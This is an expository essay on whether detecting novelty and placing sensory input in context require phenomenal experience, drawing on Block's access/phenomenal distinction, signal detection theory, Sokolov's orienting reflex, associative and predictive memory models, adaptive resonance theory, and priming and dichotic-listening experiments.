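# Whether detecting novelty and placing sensory input in context require phenomenal experience

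## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A system detects novelty when it registers an input that does not match its memories or predictions. It contextualises an input when it relates it to earlier input, to a scene or event, or to a world outside the system. People do both, other animals do at least some of this, and engineers build machines that do some of it too. A creature has phenomenal experience when there is something it is like for it to be in the state it is in. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether either capacity requires such experience or whether operations on signals and stored memory are enough.

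Suppose a woman lying awake at night hears an unfamiliar sound, a scrape that ends in a whistle. She registers it as new, and a moment later she takes it to come from something outside the window. Presumably she also experiences it, in that the sound has a certain quality for her. Although these happen close together, registering novelty and placing the sound can each occur without the other. If she had heard rain, she would have placed it outside without finding it new. A strange ringing that might have been in the street or in her own ears would have been new to her, but she would not have placed it. So an argument about one capacity does not automatically apply to the other.

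Novelty comes in grades, which differ in what memory must hold to detect them. The simplest is a rare stimulus, such as one low beep after forty high ones. The low beep is ordinary in itself, and a running count of past beeps would pick it out. Detecting a broken pattern also requires memory of the order. If high and low beeps alternate and then two high ones come in a row, the second high beep is as common as any other sound in the series, so a count would not pick it out. Detecting an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts requires still more, a memory of which things go together. Someone who hears a bark from the top of a tree needs this to find it odd, because barks and treetops are each familiar and only the pairing is new. The scrape that ends in a whistle is probably another example.

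Contextualisation has grades too. The woman may relate the sound to recent input (it is louder than the last one). She may place it in a scene or event, such as a neighbour dragging a bin through a storm. Or she may attribute it to an outside world, which means taking it to have a source that would have been there even if she had slept through the sound. A microphone with a short memory can compare a sound with recent input. It is much less clear whether signals and memory alone are enough to attribute a sound to an outside source.

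Many writers suspect that experience plays some part in detecting novelty and placing sensory input in context. *What is consciousness and what it is for* reports that researchers associate consciousness with complex tasks, particularly new ones, and that one list of abilities that may be unique to it includes "robust handling of new contexts". It also criticizes many hypotheses about the function of consciousness for leaving out the phenomenal aspect. The criticism is fair, and the problem it identifies arises from an ambiguity in the word "consciousness".

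### Experience and access

In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1994), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two things that people call "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, what it is like to see, hear, taste or be in pain. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block treats speech as the least important of these uses because he wants to allow that chimpanzees could be access-conscious.

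Experience and access could, at least conceivably, each occur without the other. Block's example of experience without access is a person in intense conversation who suddenly realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside the window. On his account, she experienced the noise throughout but gained access to it only at noon. For access without experience, he imagines a patient with "superblindsight", though he does not claim that such a patient exists. Real blindsight patients respond above chance to stimuli they report not seeing, but they have to be pressed to guess. The imagined patient prompts himself, and the knowledge that there is an X in his blind region pops into his thoughts, with no visual experience of an X.

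The drill case rests on introspection, as Block says, and not everyone accepts it. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, would class the processing of the noise before noon as unconscious, though able to become conscious in retrospect. Block himself is unsure about a similar example, in which people notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. He thinks habituation may have removed the experience of the hum, so that perhaps people experience only the change. If that is right, experience tracks novelty rather closely, but it remains open whether detecting novelty depends on experience or the reverse.

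Placing a sound also affects experience. Hearing a sound as coming from the left is a different experience from hearing it as coming from the right, an example that also comes from Block. So the woman's experience probably changed when she placed the scrape outside her window. But the disputed claim is that placing sensory input requires experience, which this example doesn't show.

Block used the distinction to expose a bad argument that recurs in discussions of novelty. Penfield observed epileptic patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on in a routine, mechanical way. The philosopher John Searle inferred that a function of consciousness is to promote flexibility and creativity, since consciousness and flexible, creative behaviour had disappeared together. Block replies that this reasoning switches from one concept of consciousness to the other.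 A patient who can no longer use information in reasoning has lost access, and that loss could explain the rigid behaviour whether or not experience has gone too. Anyone who infers from a sleeper's failure to investigate a strange noise that investigating one requires experience makes the same mistake.

### What "require" can mean

A capacity can require experience by meaning, by natural law, or only in brains built like ours. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* draws a related set of distinctions, between logical, metaphysical and physical sufficiency, and notes that necessity divides in the same way. (Philosophers disagree about whether the metaphysical kind is a kind of its own, and nothing here turns on it.)

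Some requirements hold by meaning, as a triangle requires three sides. Claims that a capacity requires experience in this sense are tested by analysis, and one coherent description of the capacity without experience is enough to refute them. The Open University's *Introducing consciousness* gives such a description for pain. In it, someone pokes the robot Cog in the eye, and Cog registers the damage, pulls back its head and says "Ouch!", but may feel nothing. A robot that registers a strange noise can be described in the same way. Novelty detection, as defined above, plainly does not require experience by meaning, because the definition mentions only input and memory. Attribution to an outside world is a harder case, because some philosophers doubt that anything without experience could represent a world at all.

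A requirement can also come from natural law. A signal requires time to cross a room because of physics, not because of what "signal" means. The Cog story is not evidence against a requirement of this kind, because a robot that we can describe as lacking feeling might still have it once built. We would need an actual system that has the capacity but lacks experience, and a good reason to believe it lacks experience, to refute a claim of natural law. We would need a theory of which physical systems have experience to support one, and no such theory is generally accepted.

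The narrowest claim is that brains like ours need experience to detect novelty and place sensory input in context. Block compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. The machine stops without water, even if an electrical computer could run the same program without any. Experience might likewise be necessary in human brains but not in other systems. Experiments on people bear directly on this claim because they can remove awareness and test whether these capacities survive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) warns that necessity is hard to establish in brains, because functions can move after damage and several areas may do the same job. In blind people, for example, the visual cortex takes on hearing, number and language.

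One of three broad answers to the question is that experience does something nothing else can. In a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, a phenomenal-consciousness system passes information from the brain's specialised modules to the executive system that controls reasoning and action. Block uses this model without endorsing it, and he thinks too little is known to judge whether a part without experience could do the same job. This leaves a gap in the argument, because experience could do the job without being required for it.

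Alternatively, experience may accompany novelty detection and the placing of sensory input in context without being necessary for either. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, distinguish two views that people often confuse. Conscious inessentialism holds that most behaviour does not need consciousness, while epiphenomenalism holds that consciousness is a by-product with no effects. An inessentialist can therefore accept that experience has effects. A steady correlation between experience and an ability would not show that the ability requires experience, since, as *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* points out, the ability may be what makes the experience possible.

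Alternatively, the right kind of processing may itself be experience. No creature could then do that processing without experience, but experience would not be something extra that helps with it. This reply has been made to the psychologist Max Velmans's argument that the analysis of unfamiliar stimuli is not conscious. If damage to a brain process abolishes an experience, the process may have caused the experience or may have been the experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the lesion would look the same to experimenters in both cases. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness*, list similar options in evolutionary terms: consciousness is an adaptation, an inseparable part of another adaptation, or a useless by-product. They set the by-product view aside.

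### How researchers establish that awareness is missing

Any experiment on the narrow claim needs a way to tell that a person was unaware of the stimulus. The most direct way is to ask her, but her answer depends on her standards for reporting an experience as well as on what she experienced.

In signal detection theory, each trial produces an internal signal of some strength. Noise alone also produces signals, and their strengths overlap with those produced by real stimuli. The observer says "seen" whenever the signal passes a criterion. If H is the proportion of real stimuli and F the proportion of blanks that she reports as seen, her sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and her criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A high c means she is reluctant to say "seen". She can become more reluctant without any change in d′ and,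 quite possibly, without any change in her experience.

In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measured how far the criterion can move. Participants watched a rapid stream of textures and pressed a button when they saw a square. In some blocks each miss brought an unpleasant tone and a small fine, and in others each false alarm did. The criterion moved from −0.30 to 0.73, while d′ hardly changed (2.12 against 2.39). A second group used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose four steps run from "no experience" to "a clear experience", and their criterion still moved from −0.59 to 0.60. A stricter criterion puts more of the stronger signals in the "unseen" category, so an apparent brain response to an unseen novelty may be a response to one that the person faintly saw.

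*Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* replies that both key findings were already familiar and had not been grounds for dismissing subjective measures. Another reason for caution is that the instructions told participants to rate their experience, but also to choose the lowest rating only if they were completely convinced that no square had appeared, which is a belief about the screen rather than about their experience. Still, the result makes it hard to accept "I saw nothing" as an accurate report when payment depends on the answer.

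Objective measures of awareness are based on how well people perform a task, not on what they say they experienced. A person counts as unaware only if she does no better than chance when choosing, say, between a square and a circle. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problems with these measures. Chance performance may only mean that the test was too insensitive to detect slight awareness. One influential priming study counted anything below 60 per cent correct as unawareness, although guessing gives 50, and the effect failed to replicate under stricter criteria. Selecting the participants who scored near chance makes the problem worse, because some of them were merely unlucky and would do better on a second test (regression to the mean).

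The test can also err the other way and count unconscious processing as awareness. Jimenez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discriminated shapes or other primes at better than chance, even though they had rated them invisible. These primes affected only the faster half of their responses, while visible primes affected slow responses as well. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* attributes such results to unconscious processing, though weak conscious signals might produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore disagree about whether above-chance choices by people who report seeing nothing are evidence of unconscious perception or of awareness. Some sceptics want psychologists to assume that all perception is conscious until somebody proves otherwise.

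Whichever test they use, experimenters studying novelty have to check whether a person was aware of the feature that made the stimulus new. A person may see that something flashed without knowing which shape it was.

Coma and similar states would avoid these difficulties if the patient were aware of nothing, but researchers infer unawareness from unresponsiveness, and the inference is shaky. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* reports on 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Of the 241 who gave no observable response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) showed a response in functional brain imaging or in electrical recordings from the scalp. Some of the 241 had a diagnosis of minimal consciousness, so the figure is not a rate for coma. Only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands showed a response on these tests, so the lack of one is weak evidence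 that a patient is unaware.

In an earlier study, researchers told a patient to imagine playing tennis. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" had triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. Adrian Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted about thirty seconds, and that it did not appear in a healthy volunteer who heard "Sharlene was playing tennis".

### Why theories read the same data differently

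Theories of consciousness disagree about which brain processes amount to experience, so even perfect measurements would not settle the dispute. Cognitive theories tie experience to the use of information beyond the sensory areas. The global neuronal workspace theory, for example, holds that information is conscious when a network of long-range neurons makes it available to memory, attention, evaluation and action. Sensory theories hold that processing within sensory areas can be enough. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires only that signals travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones, whether or not the person can report anything.

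Suppose a man absorbed in a book hears a rare tone and later denies having noticed it, while his auditory cortex shows a distinct response with feedback between its areas. A workspace theorist will say that his brain detected the novelty without experience. Someone who extends Lamme's view to hearing can say that he experienced the tone but lacked access to it. The recording is a counterexample to the claim that novelty detection requires experience, but only on the workspace reading.

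Experimenters have tried to avoid this problem by not asking for reports. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse and Tsao showed a face to one eye and a picture of tacos to the other, so that experience alternated between them. Each picture had a small dot in a different place. People and monkeys followed the dot they could see, so their eye movements showed which picture they were seeing. But researchers first had to check the method against human reports, and following a dot is itself a use of information. According to Mudrik and colleagues, activity in the prefrontal cortex falls considerably across such experiments when nobody has to report, but most studies still find parts of it linked to conscious vision.

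Mudrik and colleagues propose to treat phenomenal content and access as two necessary conditions for consciousness instead of two types of it. On this definition, the reader's response to the tone is unconscious if no other system could use it, whatever his auditory cortex was doing. A defender of Lamme will object that a definition cannot settle what the reader experienced. Under the proposal, the useful functions of consciousness could also come entirely from access. A machine might then detect a strange sound, place it outside the window and act on it without any experience. They leave open whether a machine that matched a conscious creature in every function would itself be conscious.

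## Computing novelty from signals and memory

To detect a strange sound, a machine has to compare it with some record of earlier sounds and compute how new it is. Engineers and neuroscientists have worked out several ways to do this, which differ in what the system stores in memory and how it compares new input with that memory.

### Habituation and Sokolov's stored model

An animal habituates when it responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. Its nervous system can do this without comparing anything. *Reaction-diffusion memory unit* (2019) describes a circuit behind the zebrafish's startle response, in which a neuron that responds to the stimulus inhibits the Mauthner cell, which triggers the startle. Each repetition strengthens the connections along this inhibitory route, so their strength roughly tracks the number of repetitions, and the fish becomes less likely to startle.

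A count of past encounters does not explain dishabituation. If a different stimulus interrupts the series, an animal will often respond to the old stimulus again, although the count has not changed. *Reaction-diffusion memory unit* concludes that the zebrafish circuit is too simple to produce this recovery, and points to models that compare the stimulus with something stored.

The best known of these models comes from the Soviet psychophysiologist E. N. Sokolov, who studied what Pavlov had called the "what-is-it reflex". A dog that hears an unexpected noise stops what it is doing, turns its head and pricks up its ears, and its heart slows. In *Orienting Reflex Habituation*, Sokolov explains that repetition builds a "neuronal model" of the stimulus, which records features such as its intensity, frequency, location and duration. The brain then compares each new stimulus with the model and triggers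 the reflex only if they differ, with a larger reflex for a larger mismatch.

Suppose a dog has habituated to a loud tone and now hears the same tone more quietly. If the circuit involved only counts repetitions, the response should be even weaker, because the quieter tone sends a weaker signal along the same route. On Sokolov's account, the response should return, because any change in intensity, up or down, is a mismatch with the remembered tone.

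An experiment with numbers suggests that the stored model can be quite abstract. In *The orienting reflex to changes in a conceptual stimulus dimension* (1970), four groups of twelve people saw ten numbers in counting order, and then one that was either one place or eleven places out of order. The skin's sweat response, a component of the orienting reflex, depended mainly on how far out of order the number was, whichever direction it had jumped. Since each number in the series was different from the last, a memory of printed shapes would not explain this, and the participants' brains must have stored something about the order. But the response did not clearly recover when the next number fell back into place, although Sokolov's account of dishabituation implies that it should have.

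The reflex is also an impure measure of novelty. Sokolov notes that the reflex to a habituated stimulus returns if an experimenter tells the person it is now a target, even though the stimulus has not changed. Patients with frontal lobe damage do not show this recovery, but their reflex to stimuli without assigned meaning is intact. Velden (1978), in *Some Necessary Revisions of the Neuronal Model Concept of the Orienting Response*, argued that Sokolov's models were inadequate and proposed weighting the information in a stimulus by the relevance of its context. Relevance adds something to the theory, but a system could compute it too, for example by checking the stimulus against a list of current goals.

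Sokolov describes a mechanism in the hippocampus that compares a stimulus with the model without needing an observer to look at both. Cells that detect particular features all connect to one novelty cell. Repetition weakens the connections that a stimulus uses, and the pattern of weakened connections is the model. A familiar stimulus therefore has little effect on the novelty cell, while a changed stimulus makes it fire because some of the connections it uses have not been weakened. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray also placed the comparator in the hippocampus in his theory of consciousness.

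### Matching against an associative memory

Sokolov's model fits one repeated stimulus, but a creature needs to check new input against everything it has met. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, describes a memory that could do this. The system represents each moment as a vector, a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and stores it using the vector itself as the address. This makes the memory autoassociative, meaning that each pattern is the cue for its own retrieval. The system uses new input as a cue and compares the retrieved vector with the input. If the two are essentially the same, the input is familiar and can be ignored. If they are unlike, the input is new and the system stores it. If they are similar but not the same, the system can compute the difference and use it to choose an action.

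Because the vectors are long, unrelated ones are very unlikely to be similar by chance. The cosine, a common measure of similarity, is 1 for identical vectors and about 0 for unrelated ones. If every entry is 1 or −1 at random, the cosine of two unrelated vectors of length 10,000 typically differs from 0 by only about 0.01 (one divided by the square root of 10,000). So if the woman's scrape retrieved a vector with a cosine of 0.02, the system could safely treat the sound as new. If she heard it again the next night, the cosine would be close to 1. A cosine of 0.5 would be far too high to be chance, and might mean that the sound was a variant of one she knew.

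The final comparison is essential because some memories always retrieve something. An attractor network, a neural network that settles into one of a set of stable states, reaches a stored state from any starting state (Gros, 2009, *Cognitive computation with autonomously active neural networks*). Given an unfamiliar sound, it may settle into the state for a familiar one, so its output alone would not show that the sound was new.

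This method can also register that familiar parts are in the wrong order. Kanerva gives the example of "wrord", which contains no unfamiliar letter. To encode three letters in order, the system shuffles the entries of the first letter's vector twice and those of the second letter's vector once, leaves the third alone, and multiplies the three vectors entry by entry. The same letters in a different order produce a different vector. In an experiment Kanerva describes, a program added up such vectors to make a profile for each of 21 European languages, and matched 97.3 per cent of 21,000 test sentences to the right language. This suggests that the vectors keep useful information about order, although the experiment tested classification, not novelty detection.

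One weakness is that frequent patterns reinforce each other in the memory, while rare ones fade into background noise. The system may therefore classify a sound it heard once, long ago, as new. It also needs thresholds for "the same" and "similar", and if these are loose, it will classify a good forgery as familiar.

Kanerva says that the vector for the current moment represents the robot's "subjective experience". But the novelty test uses only the numbers in the vector, and it would give the same result if the vector were described differently.

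### Surprise under a predictive model

A memory can also store what usually comes next. In Kanerva's system, each moment's vector is the address at which the next moment's vector is stored, so a recurring moment retrieves a prediction. The system compares that prediction with what happens. This detects broken patterns, but it treats every failed prediction alike, whether the expected event was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

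A model that assigns probabilities to inputs can be used to measure how unexpected each input is. If the model gave an input probability p, the surprise of that input is −log₂ p bits. An input with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and one that was certain has none.

Neuroscientists look for brain responses to broken patterns by playing sequences of five tones. For example, the last tone might differ from the others in 80 per cent of sequences (AAAAB), with all five tones the same in the rest (AAAAA). Either final tone could count as surprising, because B differs from the four tones before it but AAAAA is the rarer sequence.

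If the system only counts tones, B is more surprising than A. Every five tones contain 0.8 Bs on average, so B has a probability of 0.16 and a surprise of 2.64 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for A. If the system takes into account that the sequence began with four As, a fifth A is more surprising than a B. After four As, B has a probability of 0.8 and a surprise of 0.32 bits, while a fifth A has a probability of 0.2 and a surprise of 2.32 bits.

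Adding a little context does not always change which tone is more surprising. Suppose the system remembers only the previous tone. Within a sequence, an A is followed by another A four times out of five, because the first four tones are all As. B therefore carries 2.32 bits and a fifth A carries 0.32, the reverse of the result with the full context.

| What the system uses to predict | Surprise of B at the end | Surprise of A at the end | Average surprise per sequence |
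|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of each tone | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits | 3.17 bits |
| The previous tone | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 2.89 bits |
| All earlier tones in the sequence | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |

A system can compute all three rows from the same record of past tones. The rows differ in how much of the context the system uses, so a tone's novelty depends on that choice. The choice isn't arbitrary, because using all the earlier tones gives much lower surprise on average. That is a reason to prefer the full context here, and it doesn't depend on how the tones feel.

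Neurons could carry out at least part of this computation. *A Neuronal Model of Mismatch Negativity* (Wacongne and colleagues, 2012) simulates a network without habituating synapses. The current sound excites one group of cells, while cells that predict the sound inhibit that group. A correct prediction largely cancels the excitation, so the group responds mainly to unpredicted sounds. The network accounts for many findings about the mismatch negativity, an electrical brain response to a rare change in a repeated series of sounds.

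Predictive models have trouble with inputs that have never occurred. If the loudspeaker plays a third tone, C, a model that relies strictly on past frequencies gives it a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise, as it would a gunshot. The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for unseen events. If the model reserves a probability of one in a thousand for C, the tone carries about 10 bits of surprise, but that figure depends on how much the designer chose to reserve. Longer contexts make the problem worse. Two tones can form 16 different runs of four but more than a million runs of twenty, most of which the system will never have encountered.

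### Adaptive resonance theory

Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory in 1976 to explain how a brain can learn new things quickly without overwriting what it has already learned. The theory also led to a family of computer programs that sort inputs into categories and open a new category when no existing one fits.

Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, set out the procedure. In the simplest version, called ART 1, an input is a list of features that are either present or absent. The program first picks the stored category that the input activates most strongly. It then works out how well that category matches:

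M = (number of the input's features that the category shares) ÷ (number of features in the input)

If M reaches a threshold called the vigilance, the program assigns the input to the category and updates the category to reflect it. If not, the program suppresses that category and tries the next. If every category fails, the program creates a new one for the input.

Suppose the scrape outside the window has five features and the best category, dragging bins, shares three of them. M is then 3/5, or 0.6. With a vigilance of 0.8, the program rejects the category and forms a new one if no other category matches well enough. With a vigilance of 0.5, the program would count the scrape as another bin and trim the bin category to the features it shares with the scrape.

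Grossberg (2017) proposes in *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory* that brains run the same test by balancing excitation against inhibition. The input excites an "orienting system" in proportion to the vigilance times the input's number of features, and each matched feature inhibits that system. With the scrape, excitation is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and inhibition is 3, so the orienting system sends out a burst of arousal that shuts off the active category and starts a search for a better one.

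The categories depend on the vigilance, which Brito da Silva and colleagues admit is difficult to set. The user has to decide how strict the categories should be instead of how many there should be. Grossberg's partial solution is to raise the vigilance when a category leads to a wrong prediction, as when someone takes a fox for a dog, by just enough to reject that category. This can help only after the system has made a mistake and received feedback about it.

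ART 1 also fails to detect missing features. The formula divides by the number of features in the input, so an input that has three of a category's five features and no others scores 3/3, a perfect match. A familiar tune with some of its notes removed would not register as new. A later version, Fuzzy ART, reduces this problem by usually recording the absence of each feature as well as its presence, which doubles the length of the input. If the category has learned from one example with all five features, the same input now matches on three entries out of five and scores 0.6. The program would reject the category at a vigilance of 0.8 but still accept it at 0.5. A tune missing one note in twenty would be accepted as familiar at either setting.

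### Resonance and consciousness

In *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, Grossberg (1997) also states as a central hypothesis that all conscious states are resonant states. Resonance occurs in a brain, according to Grossberg, when a good enough match lets the cells for the features and the cells for the category excite each other, so that their activity becomes synchronised, stronger and longer-lasting. In a program, resonance just means that a category has passed the vigilance test.

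In *The resonant brain*, Grossberg (2019) says that not all resonant states are conscious. For example, he says that the resonances that stabilise the cells animals use to navigate cannot become conscious, because they do not include detectors driven by the senses or by internal states such as emotion. So his theory gives no reason to call a program conscious just because its categories resonate.

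If Grossberg is right, the mismatch step is not itself a conscious state, because a mismatch prevents or ends the resonance that consciousness requires. He applies this to a speech illusion in which people who are played "ib" and then "ga", with only a short silence between them, report "iga". In a simulation by Grossberg and two colleagues, the mismatch between "g" and "b" resets working memory before the "b" can reach resonance. On this account, the comparison uses a "b" that the listener never consciously hears.

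An entirely new sound could still become conscious on this theory, but only after the search. An unused category in ART 1 starts with every feature switched on, so it matches any input and can resonate with the new one. The woman would experience the scrape after her brain had rejected the categories that did not fit.

This argument that novelty detection does not require experience depends on a theory of consciousness that many researchers do not accept. Grossberg supports the theory mainly by showing that his models reproduce a wide range of data, but a model could reproduce the speech illusion even if resonance had nothing to do with experience. The theory also complicates the argument, because it holds that only resonant states drive the learning of new categories. Many of the woman's expectations about night sounds presumably come from resonances that were conscious at the time. So even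 if the comparison happens without experience, building the memory it uses might have required experience.

### Where these methods break down

Every method above works on some description of the input, and the result depends on what the description includes. A system that records only loudness will treat the scrape as familiar if it is as loud as rain. If the system also records the date, rain will be new every night. Kanerva thinks features are "more like afterthoughts", and remarks that in a world where everything was green, colour would not exist as a feature. His vectors have no separate slots for features, since each feature is spread across all the entries. But the system still needs a step that converts sound into a vector and sets how much weight it gets. He allows that engineers could design this step, or the system could inherit or learn it.

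Learning helps because a system can keep whatever lowers its average surprise, as the full context did with the five tones. I think this reduces the failure but doesn't eliminate it.

A system that detects novelty may miss a feature that matters, such as a whistle at the end of a scrape, if that feature has never helped it predict anything. People have the same limitation even though they have experiences. For example, nobody notices a new kind of bat call that is too high to hear.

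Random noise causes a different problem, because a system that equates surprise with novelty will always classify it as new. If an old television shows static made of 10,000 dots, each black or white with equal probability, every frame carries exactly 10,000 bits of surprise and practically no frame ever repeats. An adaptive resonance program with high vigilance would keep creating new categories for the static. *Continual Competitive Memory* (2021) describes a version that limits the number of categories, which stops noise from filling the memory but does not separate noise from sounds worth storing.

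One remedy is to subtract the expected surprise from the actual surprise. The static carries the expected 10,000 bits, so the excess is zero. But a white frame also has zero excess, because the model assigns every frame the same probability, and a viewer would notice it at once. The system needs a rival explanation, such as that the set has gone blank. Even if it gives a blank screen odds of one in a million (about 20 bits), that explains the white frame far better than a 10,000-bit coincidence does. A compression program can serve as a more general rival, since random dots have less than a one-in-a-million chance of compressing by 20 bits or more. Better processing therefore fixes this failure for static, although a system will still miss a change that none of its rival explanations captures.

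A novelty detector can miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. Suppose one sound in ten is a bark, one in ten comes from a treetop and one in ten comes from the pavement. A model that treats the kind of sound and its location as independent assigns 3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64 bits of surprisal to a bark from either place. Sokolov's novelty cell would have a similar problem if it received only separate signals for barks and treetops, because repetition would have weakened both connections.

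The model can fix this by storing which things go together. If half of all barks come from the pavement and the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a bark coming from a treetop, the totals become 4.3 bits for the pavement and 13.3 bits for the treetop. Kanerva's vectors can store pairings by multiplication. Multiplying the vectors for "bark" and "treetop" entry by entry gives a product that resembles neither of them, nor the product of "bark" and "pavement", so the pairing looks new even though the memory holds both parts.

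This works for any pairing that the system encodes. But if it encodes too many, every input becomes a new combination, even an ordinary bark, because it came on a wet Thursday just after a bus passed. The system therefore needs a way to select the combinations that matter, which is again the problem of choosing the description.

These repairs add memory, context or rival explanations, and each can be described as an operation on signals, without appeal to experience. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, Grossberg (2025) says that he derived adaptive resonance theory from everyday facts that "do not mention the mind or brain". A procedure can therefore compute novelty even if its description leaves out experience. This does not show that human brains carry out such a procedure without experience. Block's hydraulic computer, for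 example, needs water to add two numbers, although the instructions for addition do not mention water.

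## Whether identifying unfamiliar stimuli needs conscious analysis

A system can detect that an input is new without identifying it. A woman who hears an unfamiliar scrape outside her window may not know what made it, and she can rely on memory less than she could if the sound were rain. In *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?*, Velmans (1991) reviewed the evidence and rejected the view, held by many psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s, that people identify familiar things automatically but need conscious analysis to identify unfamiliar ones.

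### The two-stage model

Posner and Snyder set out a well-known version of the view in 1975. In their account, a word first activates its own trace in long-term memory, and the activation spreads to the traces of related words. This happens quickly, for many stimuli at once, and regardless of what the person intends. Koriat (1981) describes the common assumption that such automatic processes run without awareness and mostly serve habitual, overlearned associations. A central processor of limited capacity then slowly handles a few selected stimuli, one at a time. Psychologists call this second stage focal attention. Posner and Snyder held that it requires intention and awareness, and lets people form expectations about what will come next.

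An unfamiliar stimulus has no trace of its own to activate, so the fast stage cannot identify it. Bjork claimed that without the conscious processor, the system only forms a trace of the input. Mandler gave consciousness a "troubleshooting" role. A driver may handle a car more or less automatically, but if the brakes fail, she immediately becomes conscious of the problem and looks for a remedy.

The word "conscious" is ambiguous here in the way Block complained of. In 1972, Posner and Warren proposed defining a conscious process as one that uses the central processor. On that definition, the claim that unfamiliar stimuli need conscious analysis means only that they need the central processor, which could be true even if experience contributed nothing.

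### Neely's priming experiment

James Neely's 1977 experiment seemed to separate the two stages. As Velmans describes it, participants saw a word (the prime) and then a string of letters (the target), and had to decide whether the target was a word. People respond faster when the prime is related in meaning to the target, so "bird" speeds up the response to "robin". This could happen because "bird" automatically activates "robin" or because the participant is expecting a bird.

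To distinguish between these explanations, Neely told participants to expect a word connected with buildings, such as "door", whenever the prime was "body". A word related to the prime, such as "heart", was therefore unexpected.

| Prime and target | Related in meaning | Expected | After 250 milliseconds | After 750 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, robin | yes | yes | faster | faster still |
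| bird, arm | no | no | no effect | slower |
| body, door | no | yes | no effect | faster |
| body, heart | yes | no | about 40 milliseconds faster | about 40 milliseconds slower |

After 250 milliseconds, the meaning of the words affected response times but the instruction did not. By 750 milliseconds, the expectation set by the instruction outweighed the words' meaning, and "body" slowed responses to "heart" by about as much as it had sped them up before. Neely concluded that an automatic process comes first, followed by a conscious one that speeds up responses to expected words and slows responses to unexpected ones.

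This is good evidence for two processes, but it doesn't show that identifying unfamiliar stimuli requires phenomenal experience. "Heart" was unexpected, but everyone in the experiment knew the word. Neely varied the interval and the instructions, not awareness, and participants could see the prime at both intervals. To call the slower process conscious, he had to assume that following an instruction to expect something requires experience.

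Neely has since revised the theory. The University at Albany's *James H. Neely* page lists three mechanisms: automatic activation, a "strategic" expectancy, and a check, made after the target appears, of whether it is related to the prime. People use the check when deciding whether a string of letters is a word but not when reading it aloud. "Strategic" seems a better label than "conscious", since Neely did show that participants followed a strategy.

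### Analysing words in the ignored ear

Other experimenters tested whether people analyze the meaning of speech they are ignoring. They played a different message into each ear and asked the listener to repeat one of them aloud, a task called shadowing. Cherry found in 1953 that listeners could not report the meaning of the other message, or even be sure that it was in English. They always noticed whether the voice was male or female, and a few noticed something "queer" about speech played backwards. In 1959 Moray played words to the ignored ear up to 35 times, and listeners still could not recall them, even though they knew he would ask.

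When Moray put listeners' own names before the ignored message, they switched attention to that message on 51 per cent of trials. The brain must have recognised the name before attention switched. This is hard to reconcile with theories on which people analyse only the physical properties of ignored speech, but it is consistent with the two-stage model, because few words are more familiar than one's own name.

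Several later studies found that ignored words still affected listeners. Lewis found that people shadowed a word at a different speed when the ignored word was related to it in meaning. Corteen and Wood found that ignored words previously paired with electric shocks changed the skin's sweat response. Holender objected in 1986 that attention might have switched momentarily to the other ear, making listeners briefly aware of words they later failed to report.

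Some of the evidence fits this objection. When other researchers repeated Lewis's experiment, the effect appeared for the third pair of words in a list but not for the seventh, perhaps because beginners let their attention wander. Dawson and Schell found that listeners could sometimes name the shock words if they were told beforehand that they would have to, though Velmans points out that those instructions made people divide their attention, which the earlier experiments did not. In another study, single words in the ignored ear changed how people understood an ambiguous sentence, but the same words had no effect inside a sentence, probably because an isolated word is more likely to catch attention.

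Velmans thinks momentary switches of attention cannot explain the results of a study by Groeger. Listeners chose either "smug" or "cosy" to complete a sentence about how a woman looked in her new coat, while the other ear received the word "snug". When "snug" was at the threshold of awareness, they tended to choose "smug", which sounds like it. When it was below the threshold, they tended to choose "cosy", which is close to it in meaning. If attention had switched momentarily to the other ear, a fainter word should have produced the same effect, but weaker.

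The result depends on where the threshold lay, and a shift in the listeners' criterion could have moved it. But even if no one was aware of "snug", they all knew the word. Groeger's study is evidence that people can analyse the meaning of a familiar word without awareness.

### From familiar words to new sentences

Velmans therefore needed cases in which people analysed something new, and he chose sentences, since a listener can understand one that nobody has said before. In an experiment by Treisman, bilingual listeners repeated aloud the English prose they heard in one ear while she played various passages to the other, including a French translation of that prose. Just under half recognised the translation. This shows that people can analyse connected speech they are trying to ignore, but those who recognised the translation were aware of it by then.

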